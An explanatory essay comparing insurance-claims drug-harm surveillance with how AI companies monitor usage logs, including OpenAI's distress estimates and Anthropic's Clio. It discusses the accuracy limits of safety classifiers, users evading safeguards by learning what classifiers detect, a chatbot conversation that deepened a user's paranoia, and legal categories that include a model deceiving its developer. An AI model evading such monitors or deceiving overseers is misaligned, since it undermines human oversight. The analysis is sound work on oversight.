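# What Claims-Based Health Surveillance Teaches About Monitoring AI Through Usage Logs

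## What do insurance claims and AI usage logs have in common?

Claims-based health surveillance means searching insurance billing records for signs that a drug or treatment has harmed people. A claim is a request for payment that a hospital, doctor or pharmacy sends to a health insurer. It lists diagnoses, procedures or drugs, with dates, in billing codes. Most of these codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalog that gives each condition a short string of letters and digits. Researchers like claims because insurers already hold them for very large populations over many years. More recently, companies that run AI chatbots have begun to search users' stored conversations in a comparable way, looking for signs of distress or misuse, and they sometimes publish how often they find them.

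### From a harmed patient to a number

Suppose a woman takes a daily aspirin that her doctor prescribed, and her stomach lining becomes inflamed. At a clinic, the doctor records that she has gastritis and that the aspirin caused it. A coder then translates the note into two codes under American rules. The first, from the K29 group, is for gastritis. The second, T39.015A, is for an adverse effect of aspirin at the first visit. The 5 means that she took the drug correctly; an overdose would get a different digit. The clinic puts both codes on a claim, and the insurer checks it, perhaps corrects it, and pays.

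Months later an analyst searches the insurer's database for people whom drugs have harmed. She needs a case-finding rule, a written or automated rule that decides which records count as cases. In claims work this is often just a list of codes. The University of Michigan's *Adverse drug events and drug allergies* is one such list, with T39.015A under the same heading as drug-induced fever and mouth sores from medication. The analyst runs a list like this against the database, finds the woman with gastritis, and adds her to the total. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this kind of work nationally through its Sentinel system.

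She could have dropped out of the data at any point. If she had put up with the pain at home, there would be no claim. If the doctor had not suspected the aspirin, the claim would carry only the gastritis code, and a rule that looks for T39.015A would miss it. The coder could not have fixed this, because coders work from what the clinician wrote. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) require coders to take the trimester of a pregnancy from the provider's notes. If a newborn's illness could have come from the birth or from a later infection, and the notes do not show which, the coder must attribute it to the birth. An analyst who sees only the code cannot tell whether it reflects the clinician's judgment or this default.

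So somebody has to check the rule against a better source, which epidemiologists call the reference standard. In the FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), the agency's guidance to drug companies on using claims and health records in studies, expert review of the full medical record is the typical example. The guidance has its own name for a case-finding rule, "operational definition", and it sets out the check as a two-by-two table. Here is one with made-up numbers, for 100 patients whose full records an expert has read:

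| | Expert: harmed by the drug | Expert: not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule flags the patient** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **Rule does not flag the patient** | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rule finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. Sensitivity and specificity use the column totals, while positive predictive value uses the total of the top row, so a rule can do well on one measure and badly on another.

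The rule's total of 24 is close to the true 20 only by luck. Eight of the 24, a third, are not cases, and the four cases the rule missed happen to offset half of that error. The expert can also be wrong. The FDA warns that a reference standard may itself have serious limitations. For example, if the doctor never connected the stomach pain with the aspirin, the expert who reads the doctor's notes may not connect them either.

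### From a conversation to a percentage

Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks spiraling into paranoia while talking with ChatGPT. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him get out of it. The conversation with ChatGPT survived as text, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied it in full and found things nobody had noticed.

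An AI company keeps its own copy of such a conversation in a usage log, the stored record of what users and an AI system exchanged, along with data such as time and account. The company can use the log to measure a problem only if someone searches it for that problem. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were for a time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. A conversation like Brooks's could therefore be stored in full without being included in any count.

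By October 2025 OpenAI had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should respond. At this scale, companies apply such definitions largely with classifiers, models that assign a label to a text, such as "possible self-harm". (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a tool named Clio for sorting conversations in bulk.) OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. If Brooks had been chatting then and the system had flagged him for possible psychosis or mania, he would have been one of about seven in every 10,000 active users.

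The figure for psychosis or mania depends on the denominator, falling from 0.07% of users to 0.01% of messages. One person can show signs of more than one kind of trouble, so adding the percentages for different categories would count some people twice. OpenAI called all these figures initial estimates that might change materially.

A company can use flags to act on individual cases as well as to compile statistics. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, describes how automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and the company tells the police if the danger to others seems imminent and credible. This is more like responding to a hospital alarm than conducting a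 survey. OpenAI does not explain in either document whether it uses the same classifiers for enforcement and for the published percentages.

### Three kinds of source

Insurance claims and AI usage logs are both records created for purposes other than monitoring harm. Most of what the public hears about harm from drugs or AI comes from other sources.

One alternative is to wait for reports of suspected side effects. Drug regulators keep large databases of these reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in, some voluntarily and some because the law requires it. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, holds more than 38 million reports from over 150 countries, according to *Interplay of Spontaneous Reporting and Longitudinal Healthcare Databases for Signal Management* (Crisafulli, Bate and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares such reports with claims and health records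 and finds neither better overall. Reports arrive almost at once and often describe what happened. They can concern any substance a person takes, including herbal products and illicit drugs, whereas claims usually cover only what a doctor prescribed or a pharmacist dispensed. If the woman with gastritis bought her aspirin in a supermarket, her claims would show the illness but not the drug. A report, however, exists only if someone suspected the drug, and it concerns only people who came to harm. Claims also cover patients who took the drug and stayed well, and patients who fell ill without it, so an analyst can work out how much more common the illness is among those who took it.

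Legal duties to report AI harm are recent and differ in scope. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a "serious incident", depending on the harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include catastrophic harm, injury through loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Brooks's three weeks would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the Californian law.

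His case became public through the press, which is also the source for some databases of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor in which a machine-learning model scans news stories for reports of harm. Others, such as the AI Incident Database, also take submissions from the public, so reports and news overlap. I don't think drug safety has a comparable routine source. The nearest may be social media, which Crisafulli and colleagues leave out of their comparison because drug-safety monitoring does not use it consistently.

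### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

Nobody created insurance claims or AI usage logs to measure harm. According to the FDA, the purpose of claims is to support payment, and they may reflect a patient's disease badly or not at all. Users want logs so they can reopen old conversations, and companies want them to improve the next model. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, for this second purpose. OpenAI also turns aggregated data from its individual plans into statistics on adoption, which it published in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Because measuring harm means reusing records made for other purposes, it is reasonable to expect some of the same errors in claims and logs. This does not prove that those errors occur, and evidence about billing codes cannot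 settle how well a classifier works.

The most obvious difference is that logs hold full text, while claims hold codes. By the time an analyst sees a claim, a doctor and a coder have already decided what happened, and most of the detail is gone. Analysts interpret a log after it is recorded, and anyone with access can reinterpret it by writing a better definition, rerunning the classifier on the old conversations, or reading them, as Adler did. But reading does not scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

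The full text of a conversation is also an incomplete record of what happened to the user. The claim for the woman with gastritis records an injury because that is what the clinic treated, and a log similarly records only what a person typed. An analyst who doubts a label can reread the conversation to check what the user wrote, but finding out what happened afterwards usually requires another source, such as medical records or an account from family. OpenAI's 0.15% is therefore the share of users who showed signs of being suicidal in their conversations. Some of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, some may have been helped by it, and some may have been harmed by it, but the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

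Insurers don't make the drugs that appear in their claims, but OpenAI built ChatGPT, keeps its logs, defines what counts as a troubling conversation and chooses which results to publish. Drug companies also keep databases of reports about their own products, but regulators keep separate ones. AI has little like these regulator databases so far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that major AI developers scored 15% on average for disclosing the effects of their models in use, the lowest result for any area in a 2024 index of their openness.

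Finally, some users hide what they are doing because they want a chatbot's help with a crime. Patients conceal things from doctors too, but a woman with gastritis has little reason to disguise it from her insurer. OpenAI lists sophisticated attempts to evade its safeguards among its hard cases, and when it bans a user it also tries to find that person's other accounts and stop new ones. A low count of this kind of misuse can mean that little is going on, or that the people involved have learned what the classifier detects.

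### Who has borrowed from health surveillance

The idea of treating AI somewhat like a drug on the market began in medicine, where Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) discusses five drug-safety practices that hospitals might adopt for their AI systems: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, tests of causation, and publication of known adverse events. Some of these carry over well. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor may stop it and see whether the reaction goes away. Similarly, engineers can try to reproduce an AI system's error under the same conditions. Balendran and colleagues were wary of relying on automatic logs, which may lack the clinical context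 of an error and can be hard to interpret. A later viewpoint, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, treats algorithmovigilance as an established term and extends it to complaints and user behavior.

In the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a government system for reporting AI harm, modeled partly on systems for vaccine safety, aviation and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report harms, while users could do so voluntarily. The system would start with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones.

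Both proposals draw mainly on the reporting side of health surveillance. Claims analysts have to find a few true cases among many records made for another purpose. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its 2025 figures, where it compares its search for unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very good test for such a disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

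## How accurately do billing codes identify harm to patients?

Researchers who check billing codes against patients' charts find that the codes identify some conditions well, such as diabetes and heart attacks, but miss most of the harm that drugs cause. Accuracy depends a lot on what the analyst is looking for and how she writes the rule for finding cases. The database alone can't explain the difference, because the same hospitals submit both kinds of code.

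### How an analyst builds a rule

The FDA wants researchers to define a condition in medical terms before looking for codes. One of its examples is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A patient might count as a case if the symptoms start suddenly, get worse fast, and include at least one major sign in the skin and one in the heart or lungs. A claim shows none of this, so the analyst has to work out which combinations of codes, dates and places of care a real case would produce.

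*Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing* (Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule that other researchers wrote for the FDA's Mini-Sentinel program. Patients can qualify in three ways. A hospital or emergency visit counts if it ends with a diagnosis code for anaphylaxis. An outpatient visit needs the same code and, on the same day, a code for a symptom, procedure or treatment that often goes with anaphylaxis. To include patients whose doctors may have missed the diagnosis, the rule also counts a hospital or emergency visit with a vague code, such as "allergy unspecified", if that day's records also contain two supporting codes from separate lists.

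Whoever writes such a rule has to choose each part of it, starting with how many codes to include. *Evaluating adverse drug event reporting in administrative data from emergency departments* (Hohl, Kuramoto and colleagues, 2013) lists 650 codes that might indicate harm from a drug and groups them by how strongly they indicate it. The code for drug-induced lung disease is among the strongest because it names the cause, while the code for gastric ulcer is among the weakest because either aspirin or an infection can cause an ulcer.

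A code's accuracy can also depend on its position in the claim, which usually has one main diagnosis with others listed after it. Wright, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *The Validity of Claims-Based Algorithms to Identify Serious Hypersensitivity Reactions*, searched the claims of older American women on Medicare, the public insurance program, for osteonecrosis of the jaw. In this rare condition, part of the jawbone dies, possibly as a side effect of some osteoporosis drugs. The researchers accepted the relevant codes in any position. Experts who read the charts confirmed only six cases. The code was the main diagnosis in all six, compared with 28% of the 78 false cases.

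Requiring a treatment or procedure code can make an even bigger difference. In *Development and Validation of Claims-based Algorithms for Identifying Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*, a Japanese study, the diagnosis code alone found 92.6% of the patients in hospital with COVID-19, but only 11.0% of the patients it flagged were real cases. Combining the diagnosis with procedure codes raised the share of flagged patients who were real cases to 70.3%, while still finding 91.9% of the patients with COVID-19.

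A stricter rule usually has a larger downside than that. *Validity of diagnostic codes used to ascertain maternal injuries during pregnancy* (Ahmed, Deria and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules on the same women. From 6,297 births at a North Carolina medical center, the researchers drew 100 women whom a broad rule had flagged for an injury during pregnancy and 100 whom it had not. Two reviewers read every chart without knowing which group a woman came from. The researchers then narrowed the rule in two ways, by dropping outpatient visits, where an old diagnosis can carry over onto a new claim, and by keeping only "external cause" codes, which record how an injury happened, such as in a fall or car crash.

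| Codes that count | Settings that count | Women flagged | Injuries confirmed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury codes | Any | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| All injury codes | Hospital or emergency | 75 | 64 | 85% |
| External cause codes only | Any | 59 | 57 | 97% |
| External cause codes only | Hospital or emergency | 51 | 51 | 100% |

The strictest rule flags only women whose injuries the reviewers had confirmed, but it misses 20 of those 71 women. Of the 29 false cases under the broadest rule, 11 were injuries from before the pregnancy, 7 were muscle strains or back pain, and 5 were injuries from the delivery itself, such as damage to the bladder during a cesarean.

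An analyst can't know any of this until someone reads the patients' charts, which are hard to get. Wright and colleagues first asked patients for permission, and 32 gave it. They then asked hospitals and doctors directly, and ended up with 258 of the 716 records they wanted. Reviewers also disagree. At the two health systems that Williamson and colleagues studied, agreement between reviewers was about 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

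### How much drug harm the codes miss

Hohl and colleagues ran an unusually demanding test, in which clinicians judged drug harm while the patient was still there instead of relying on charts. In two Vancouver emergency departments in 2008 and 2009, a pharmacist and the treating doctor each assessed the patient without knowing the other's opinion, and a committee settled disagreements. They found drug harm in 221 of 1,574 patients. The researchers then looked up the same visits in the coded records that the local health authority routinely sends to a national database.

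Codes that clearly named a drug harm appeared for 15 of the 221 patients harmed by a drug, a sensitivity of 6.8%. The same codes appeared for 18 of the 1,353 unharmed patients, which gives a specificity of 98.7% and a positive predictive value of 45.5%. When the researchers added codes that suggest drug harm, such as gastric ulcer, they found 62 of the harmed patients, or 28.1%. But false positives rose from 18 to 166, and the positive predictive value fell to 27.2%.

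The study defined drug harm broadly. About a quarter of the events happened because a patient had *not* taken or received a drug, as when a diabetic skipped insulin, and a coder would have little reason to file that as a drug's adverse effect. But the broad definition doesn't explain all the misses, because the clear codes found 2 of the 59 patients whose only event was an ordinary adverse reaction at an appropriate dose. The coders also had better information than usual, because the pharmacists had told the doctors about every case they suspected and noted it in the patient's record.

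*Adverse drug events in German hospital routine data* (Kuklik, Stausberg and Jöckel, 2017) comes closest to showing where the information is lost. Reviewers at four German hospitals read the charts of 1,510 patients who had stayed at least ten days, and found 495 cases in which a drug had harmed someone during the stay. The hospitals had coded 60 of these (12.1%) as drug-related. They had coded another 186 as an illness without mentioning a drug, as a hospital might record gastritis but not the aspirin that caused it. The other 249 had no matching code.

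The same researchers also started from the codes and checked them against patients' charts, using 807 codes that they had picked as strong signs of drug harm. The charts confirmed the illness in 91.2% of cases, but drug harm in only 65.1%. They confirmed drug harm in 94.4% of cases coded as widespread drug rashes, but in only 5.6% of those coded as mental and behavioral disorders due to opioids, mainly because the opioid codes tend to reflect misuse or illegal drugs, which the study did not count as drug harm.

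Codes identify harm more accurately when the rule only has to establish that something happened, whatever the cause. *Sensitivity and specificity of an algorithm based on medico-administrative data* (Oger, Botrel and colleagues, 2019) tested a rule for detecting major bleeding, a serious side effect of blood thinners, on 16,012 stays at a hospital in Rennes, France. The rule found 482 of 736 major bleeds, a sensitivity of 65%. Of the 637 stays it flagged, 155 were false positives, mostly real bleeds that the expert did not consider serious enough to count as major.

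In 107 of the 254 missed cases, the emergency department had entered a bleeding code that was on the rule's list, but by discharge the main diagnosis had usually become whatever caused the bleeding. These changes weren't mistakes, and German coding rules require something similar, according to *Regional and temporal variations in coding of hospital diagnoses*. If doctors trace a bleed in the upper gut to an ulcer, the coder must record the ulcer. An analyst who searches such data for bleeding will therefore tend to miss cases where doctors found the cause.

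Published estimates of how accurately billing codes identify opioid overdoses vary too widely for an average to be useful. Mbutiwi, Yapo and colleagues (2024) screened 1,990 studies for *Sensitivity and specificity of International Classification of Diseases algorithms (ICD-9 and ICD-10)* and could use three. In one, 44 of 3,203 emergency visits by San Francisco patients who took opioids long term for pain were overdoses. A short list of opioid-poisoning codes found 11 of the 44 and wrongly flagged two other visits. A longer list, which added codes for drug abuse and unspecified drug poisoning, found 25 and wrongly flagged 119. In a study at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Oregon and Washington State, the codes found more than 97% of overdoses. But about half the events in that study were overdoses, because the researchers had selected people already under suspicion or at high risk.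 The chart reviewers had also seen the diagnoses that the code-based rule picked out. In the third study, on deaths in Ontario, sensitivity ranged from 72% to 89% depending on the code list.

Flaws in the reference standard can make billing codes look more or less accurate than they are. Hohl and colleagues cite two earlier studies which suggest that emergency charts leave out about 40% of drug harm, so checking codes against charts alone overstates their accuracy. The Ontario study understated the codes' accuracy because it treated coroners' reports as always right. When Mbutiwi and colleagues reanalyzed its data without that assumption, the sensitivity estimates rose to between 84% and 95%.

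### What the well-coded conditions have in common

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Validated Administrative Data-Based ICD-10 Algorithms for Chronic Conditions*, reviewed 61 studies of rules for identifying long-lasting illnesses from billing codes. They found rules with both sensitivity and positive predictive value of at least 70% for more than 40 conditions, including several cancers, heart conditions and kidney diseases. About half the studies reached that level, and nearly all the others had what the reviewers called moderate validity. These results are far better than any in the studies of drug harm, but the 70% threshold is not very high. A rule can meet it while missing three in ten patients who have the disease, and while three in ten of those it flags don't have it. Because the review was looking for rules that work, its results describe the best that researchers have managed,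 and an analyst who writes her own code list may do worse.

Billing codes tend to identify harm more accurately when they are specific. In Rennes, 96% of the brain bleeds that the rule flagged were real, compared with 72% of the bleeds in the digestive tract. Among "other" bleeds, which ranged from nosebleeds to blood in the urine, 60 of 147 (41%) were real. (The paper's abstract gives 59%, but its table shows that this is the share of *false* cases.) Wright and colleagues found a similar pattern. All 12 anaphylaxis records with enough information were real cases, while the rule for bone death in the jaw had a positive predictive value of 7.1%. Nearly half of its false cases came from a catch-all code for unspecified jaw problems.

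But a specific code is useful only if people enter it. Medicare claims had a code for dying jawbone, but the researchers obtained only four charts with it, and one was a real case. Five of the six real cases had a general code for jaw inflammation instead.

Treatment also affects whether harm is coded, probably because a patient who needs more care generates more records and gives the hospital more reason to document the cause. In Vancouver, the clear codes identified 18.2% of drug harm among admitted patients and 2.1% among those sent home. *Missed Registration of Disease Codes for Pediatric Anaphylaxis at the Emergency Department* covers 184 children who met the criteria for anaphylaxis. Only 23 of them, or one in eight, received an anaphylaxis code, so a code can be right nearly every time it appears and still be absent from most cases. Children were more likely to receive the code if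 staff had given them epinephrine or fluids.

The third difference is whether someone has to judge the cause, and the evidence for this one seems the strongest. Kuklik and colleagues found that hospitals coded about half the harm in some form but only an eighth of it as drug-related, probably in part because coders depend on the doctor to name the drug. But Ahmed and colleagues found that the external cause codes were right 97% of the time, presumably because a woman who has been in a car crash can say so, whereas someone has to infer that aspirin inflamed a stomach.

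Some chronic conditions also require judgment to diagnose, and codes identify them poorly. According to *Identifying cases of chronic pain using health administrative data*, earlier rules found 32% to 42% of patients with fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm, and 4% to 7% of patients with chronic regional pain syndrome. However, *Methods for identifying 30 chronic conditions* rates the rules for chronic pain as high-validity, along with those for diabetes and heart attack, and the rules for depression as moderate. The three differences are a pattern across studies that used different rules in several countries, and no one has tested each difference separately, so they will not predict every case.

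### Why researchers often check only the flagged cases

To calculate positive predictive value, a researcher needs only the charts of patients whom the rule flagged. To learn how many cases the rule missed, she also has to check the charts of patients it did not flag, nearly all of which will contain no case. Rennes had more than 15,000 unflagged charts, and Oger and colleagues called reading them all "simply unrealistic". They first used a computer search to discard 14,053 of the 16,012 stays, and one expert then read the remaining 1,959.

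Many studies don't measure how many cases the codes miss. Oger and colleagues criticize earlier studies of bleeding codes for concentrating on positive predictive value. Of 19 French validation studies in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, 17 reported positive predictive value, 14 reported sensitivity and 12 reported specificity. Wright and colleagues checked only flagged patients, so they couldn't tell how many women with dying jawbone tissue the rule missed.

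A small sample of unflagged patients helps, but its raw counts can't simply be combined with those from flagged patients to calculate sensitivity. Ahmed and colleagues found four missed injuries among their 100 unflagged women. Adding these to the 71 confirmed cases would suggest that the rule found 71 of 75 injuries, or 95%, but the researchers picked equal numbers from two groups of very different sizes. Suppose that the rule flags one woman in ten. Of the 6,297 women, it would then flag about 630, of whom about 447 would be real cases. Among the other 5,667, a 4% miss rate means about 227 missed injuries, so the real sensitivity would be around 66%. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this error by not reporting sensitivity, but Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, report that more than half of the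 validation studies they surveyed may have given biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

In studies that compare risks, false cases can matter more than missed ones, provided the rule for identifying cases misses the same share in each group. The FDA accepts this reasoning. Suppose a new drug causes 40 bleeds per 10,000 patients and an older drug causes 20. A rule that misses half the bleeds in both groups, and never flags a false one, will count 20 and 10. Both counts are wrong, but the analyst still correctly concludes that the new drug doubles the risk. The share of missed cases can easily differ between groups, though. Doctors who have read a warning about the new drug may look harder for bleeding in patients who take it, and part of the measured difference in risk will then come from that extra attention.

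The argument doesn't work for someone who wants to know how much harm there is. The analyst who counts 20 bleeds per 10,000 patients has reported half the true number, and she can't detect the error from a positive predictive value of 100%. For rare outcomes, the FDA describes an approach in which the researcher starts with a broad rule that misses very little, then has someone check every case it flags. This removes the false cases and keeps most of the real ones, but it requires reading a lot of charts.

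### Why a rule can fail in another hospital

Most analysts don't validate their own rules, and many don't borrow a validated rule either. Wang and colleagues found that only 26.6% of the studies they surveyed used a validated rule. Borrowing one is better than using an unvalidated rule, but its accuracy may not carry over to a new study. *Accuracy of ICD-9 codes in identifying patients with peptic ulcer* reports that the code for gastric ulcer had a positive predictive value of 89% in one Italian study of bleeding in the upper gut and 66% in a later Italian study with the same aims.

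Part of the reason is that positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the patients, even if the rule and the coders work equally well everywhere. Another part is where patients go for care. *Defining upper gastrointestinal bleeding from linked primary and secondary care data* combined the records of general practices and hospitals in England and found 45,472 bleeds. Of these, 26% had a specific bleeding code in both sources, 34% only in the hospital data, and 41% only in the general practice data. An analyst using only the hospital data would therefore have studied largely different patients from one using only the general practice data.

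In a recent study, Williamson and colleagues worked with text as well as codes. They built models that search doctors' notes for words such as "anaphylaxis" and "epinephrine", and tested them at two American health systems, Kaiser Permanente Washington and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They scored each model by how often it ranks a real case above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The text-based models scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on Kaiser's records, but only between 0.51 and 0.60 on Vanderbilt's.

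The text-based models that the researchers trained at Vanderbilt did well on Kaiser's records and badly on Vanderbilt's own, so the models had not simply learned the habits of one place. The difference was in the notes. Kaiser Permanente Washington has no hospitals or emergency departments of its own, so its notes came from outpatient visits and patients' messages, often after the reaction was over. Vanderbilt's came partly from hospital stays in which anaphylaxis was rarely the main concern, so a mention of it could be hard to find. Models based on diagnosis codes were similarly mediocre at both places, with scores from 0.66 to 0.75.

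Insurance claims therefore have no single accuracy figure. In a single hospital in a single year, one rule was right about 96% of the brain bleeds it flagged and 41% of the miscellaneous bleeds. An accuracy figure applies only to the rule, outcome and setting it was measured for, and changing any of them requires a new check. All the evidence for this comes from health records, but it would be surprising if AI usage logs were different. A good result for a classifier that looks for suicidal intent in one chatbot's conversations would be weak evidence about a classifier for psychosis, or about the same classifier on a product that people use for other things.

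## How do AI companies count harmful conversations, and how well is the counting checked?

AI companies count harmful conversations in two main ways. In one, experts describe harmful conversations and a classifier searches for them. In the other, a model summarizes a large sample of conversations and software groups similar summaries so that staff can look for worrying groups. Companies have published many tests, but very few measure how often a flagged user was really at risk or how many at-risk users the system missed. Most measure other things, such as whether the chatbot responded well to someone in distress.

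### Counting from a written definition

OpenAI used the first method for its October 2025 figures. It describes a cycle in which staff define a type of harm, begin to measure it, ask outside mental health experts to review the definitions, retrain the model to respond better, and measure again. Writing the definitions, which are set out in taxonomies, takes judgment. For example, the definition of emotional reliance has to distinguish people who just enjoy talking to ChatGPT from people who seem attached to it at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. By that definition, about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment.

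The mental health taxonomy also includes milder signs, such as an isolated delusion, but the published 0.07% covers only possible psychosis and mania. If OpenAI had chosen a different cutoff, the percentage would have been different for the same users in the same week.

A reader judging such a count would want the classifier's sensitivity and positive predictive value in each category. OpenAI did not report either measure with the figures or in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document it released the same day. It did warn that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

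### What the clinicians were rating

OpenAI did publish a figure for how often clinicians agreed on whether the model's responses were desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations and, according to OpenAI, agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A clinician can think a reply is excellent without deciding whether the user was suicidal, so this agreement rate is not a direct check on the 0.15%.

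The agreement isn't very high either. When there are only two possible answers, raters with similar habits will agree at least half the time by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement of 71% to 77% works out to 0.54 at best, and perhaps much less, compared with about 0.65 for the chart reviewers in the anaphylaxis study. If specialists disagree this often about a reply they can read in full, they may well disagree about the state of a user they can't examine, though nobody has published that comparison for ChatGPT.

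OpenAI's other scores also measure responses. For example, its updated model gave acceptable responses in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time, apparently by subtracting 91 from 100. The million in the headline comes from applying 0.15% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That arithmetic is correct, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the classifier.

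Testing of models' responses has improved since then. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from various companies, using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Neither project tests how accurately companies count harmful conversations. Transluce designed its simulated users to be in crisis, so no classifier had to find them among millions of ordinary users.

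### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier built on a taxonomy finds only what the taxonomy's authors thought to include. Anthropic built Clio partly to get around this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system as it was in December 2024, when it ran on models that are now several generations old. It works in this order:

1. Analysts choose a set of conversations, usually a random sample of traffic from individual rather than business customers.
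2. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Simple facts, such as the number of turns, need no model.
3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups, sometimes thousands of them.
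4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and description.
5. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad to narrow.
6. Analysts browse the groups on a map or as a tree, and can color them by language, size or other features.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a social media caption about video marketing for small businesses. Clio put the request in a narrow group for social media captions. That group was part of a wider one for social media content, which was part of a top-level group for digital marketing. In ordinary research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Anthropic turns off both safeguards for safety investigations, where a few authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts.

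Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but the accounts turned out to be working together, and Anthropic removed them. However, Clio can only show patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent.

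### How Anthropic tested Clio

The largest test of Clio used invented conversations because their correct topics were known in advance. Staff chose 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning, and Claude generated 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and grouped these, then matched each group to one of the 20 topics. It was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it was 84% accurate. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's tendency to avoid such topics explains part of the drop, by making the invented conversations worse and interfering with the sorting. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

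This is good evidence that Clio could sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it could count harmful ones. Every conversation in the second set was about something harmful, so the test measured how well Clio distinguished between kinds of harm, not how well it would find a few harmful conversations among many harmless ones. Claude also wrote the conversations it later sorted, and real users are probably vaguer and more confusing than the ones Claude simulated.

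Reviewers read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools, and judged that Clio had summarized 96% accurately. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The reviewers and the model also rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, meaning they put the conversations in a similar order. That was enough for comparing groups, which was Anthropic's purpose. It wouldn't be enough for a count, because a model that rated nearly every conversation a point too high could greatly overcount the concerning ones and still have a very high rank correlation.

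### When one model checks another

Anthropic then used these concern ratings to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across groups was 0.71, so groups with higher ratings usually had a larger share flagged. One exception was a group titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", in which the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. They had also flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

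This is very useful to an engineer who wants to improve a classifier, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, because the reference standard was itself a model's rating, which the researchers say they treated as the ground truth for this comparison. The 31% therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers missed 69% of the harmful roleplay. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable fiction, and someone would have to read them to find out how many.

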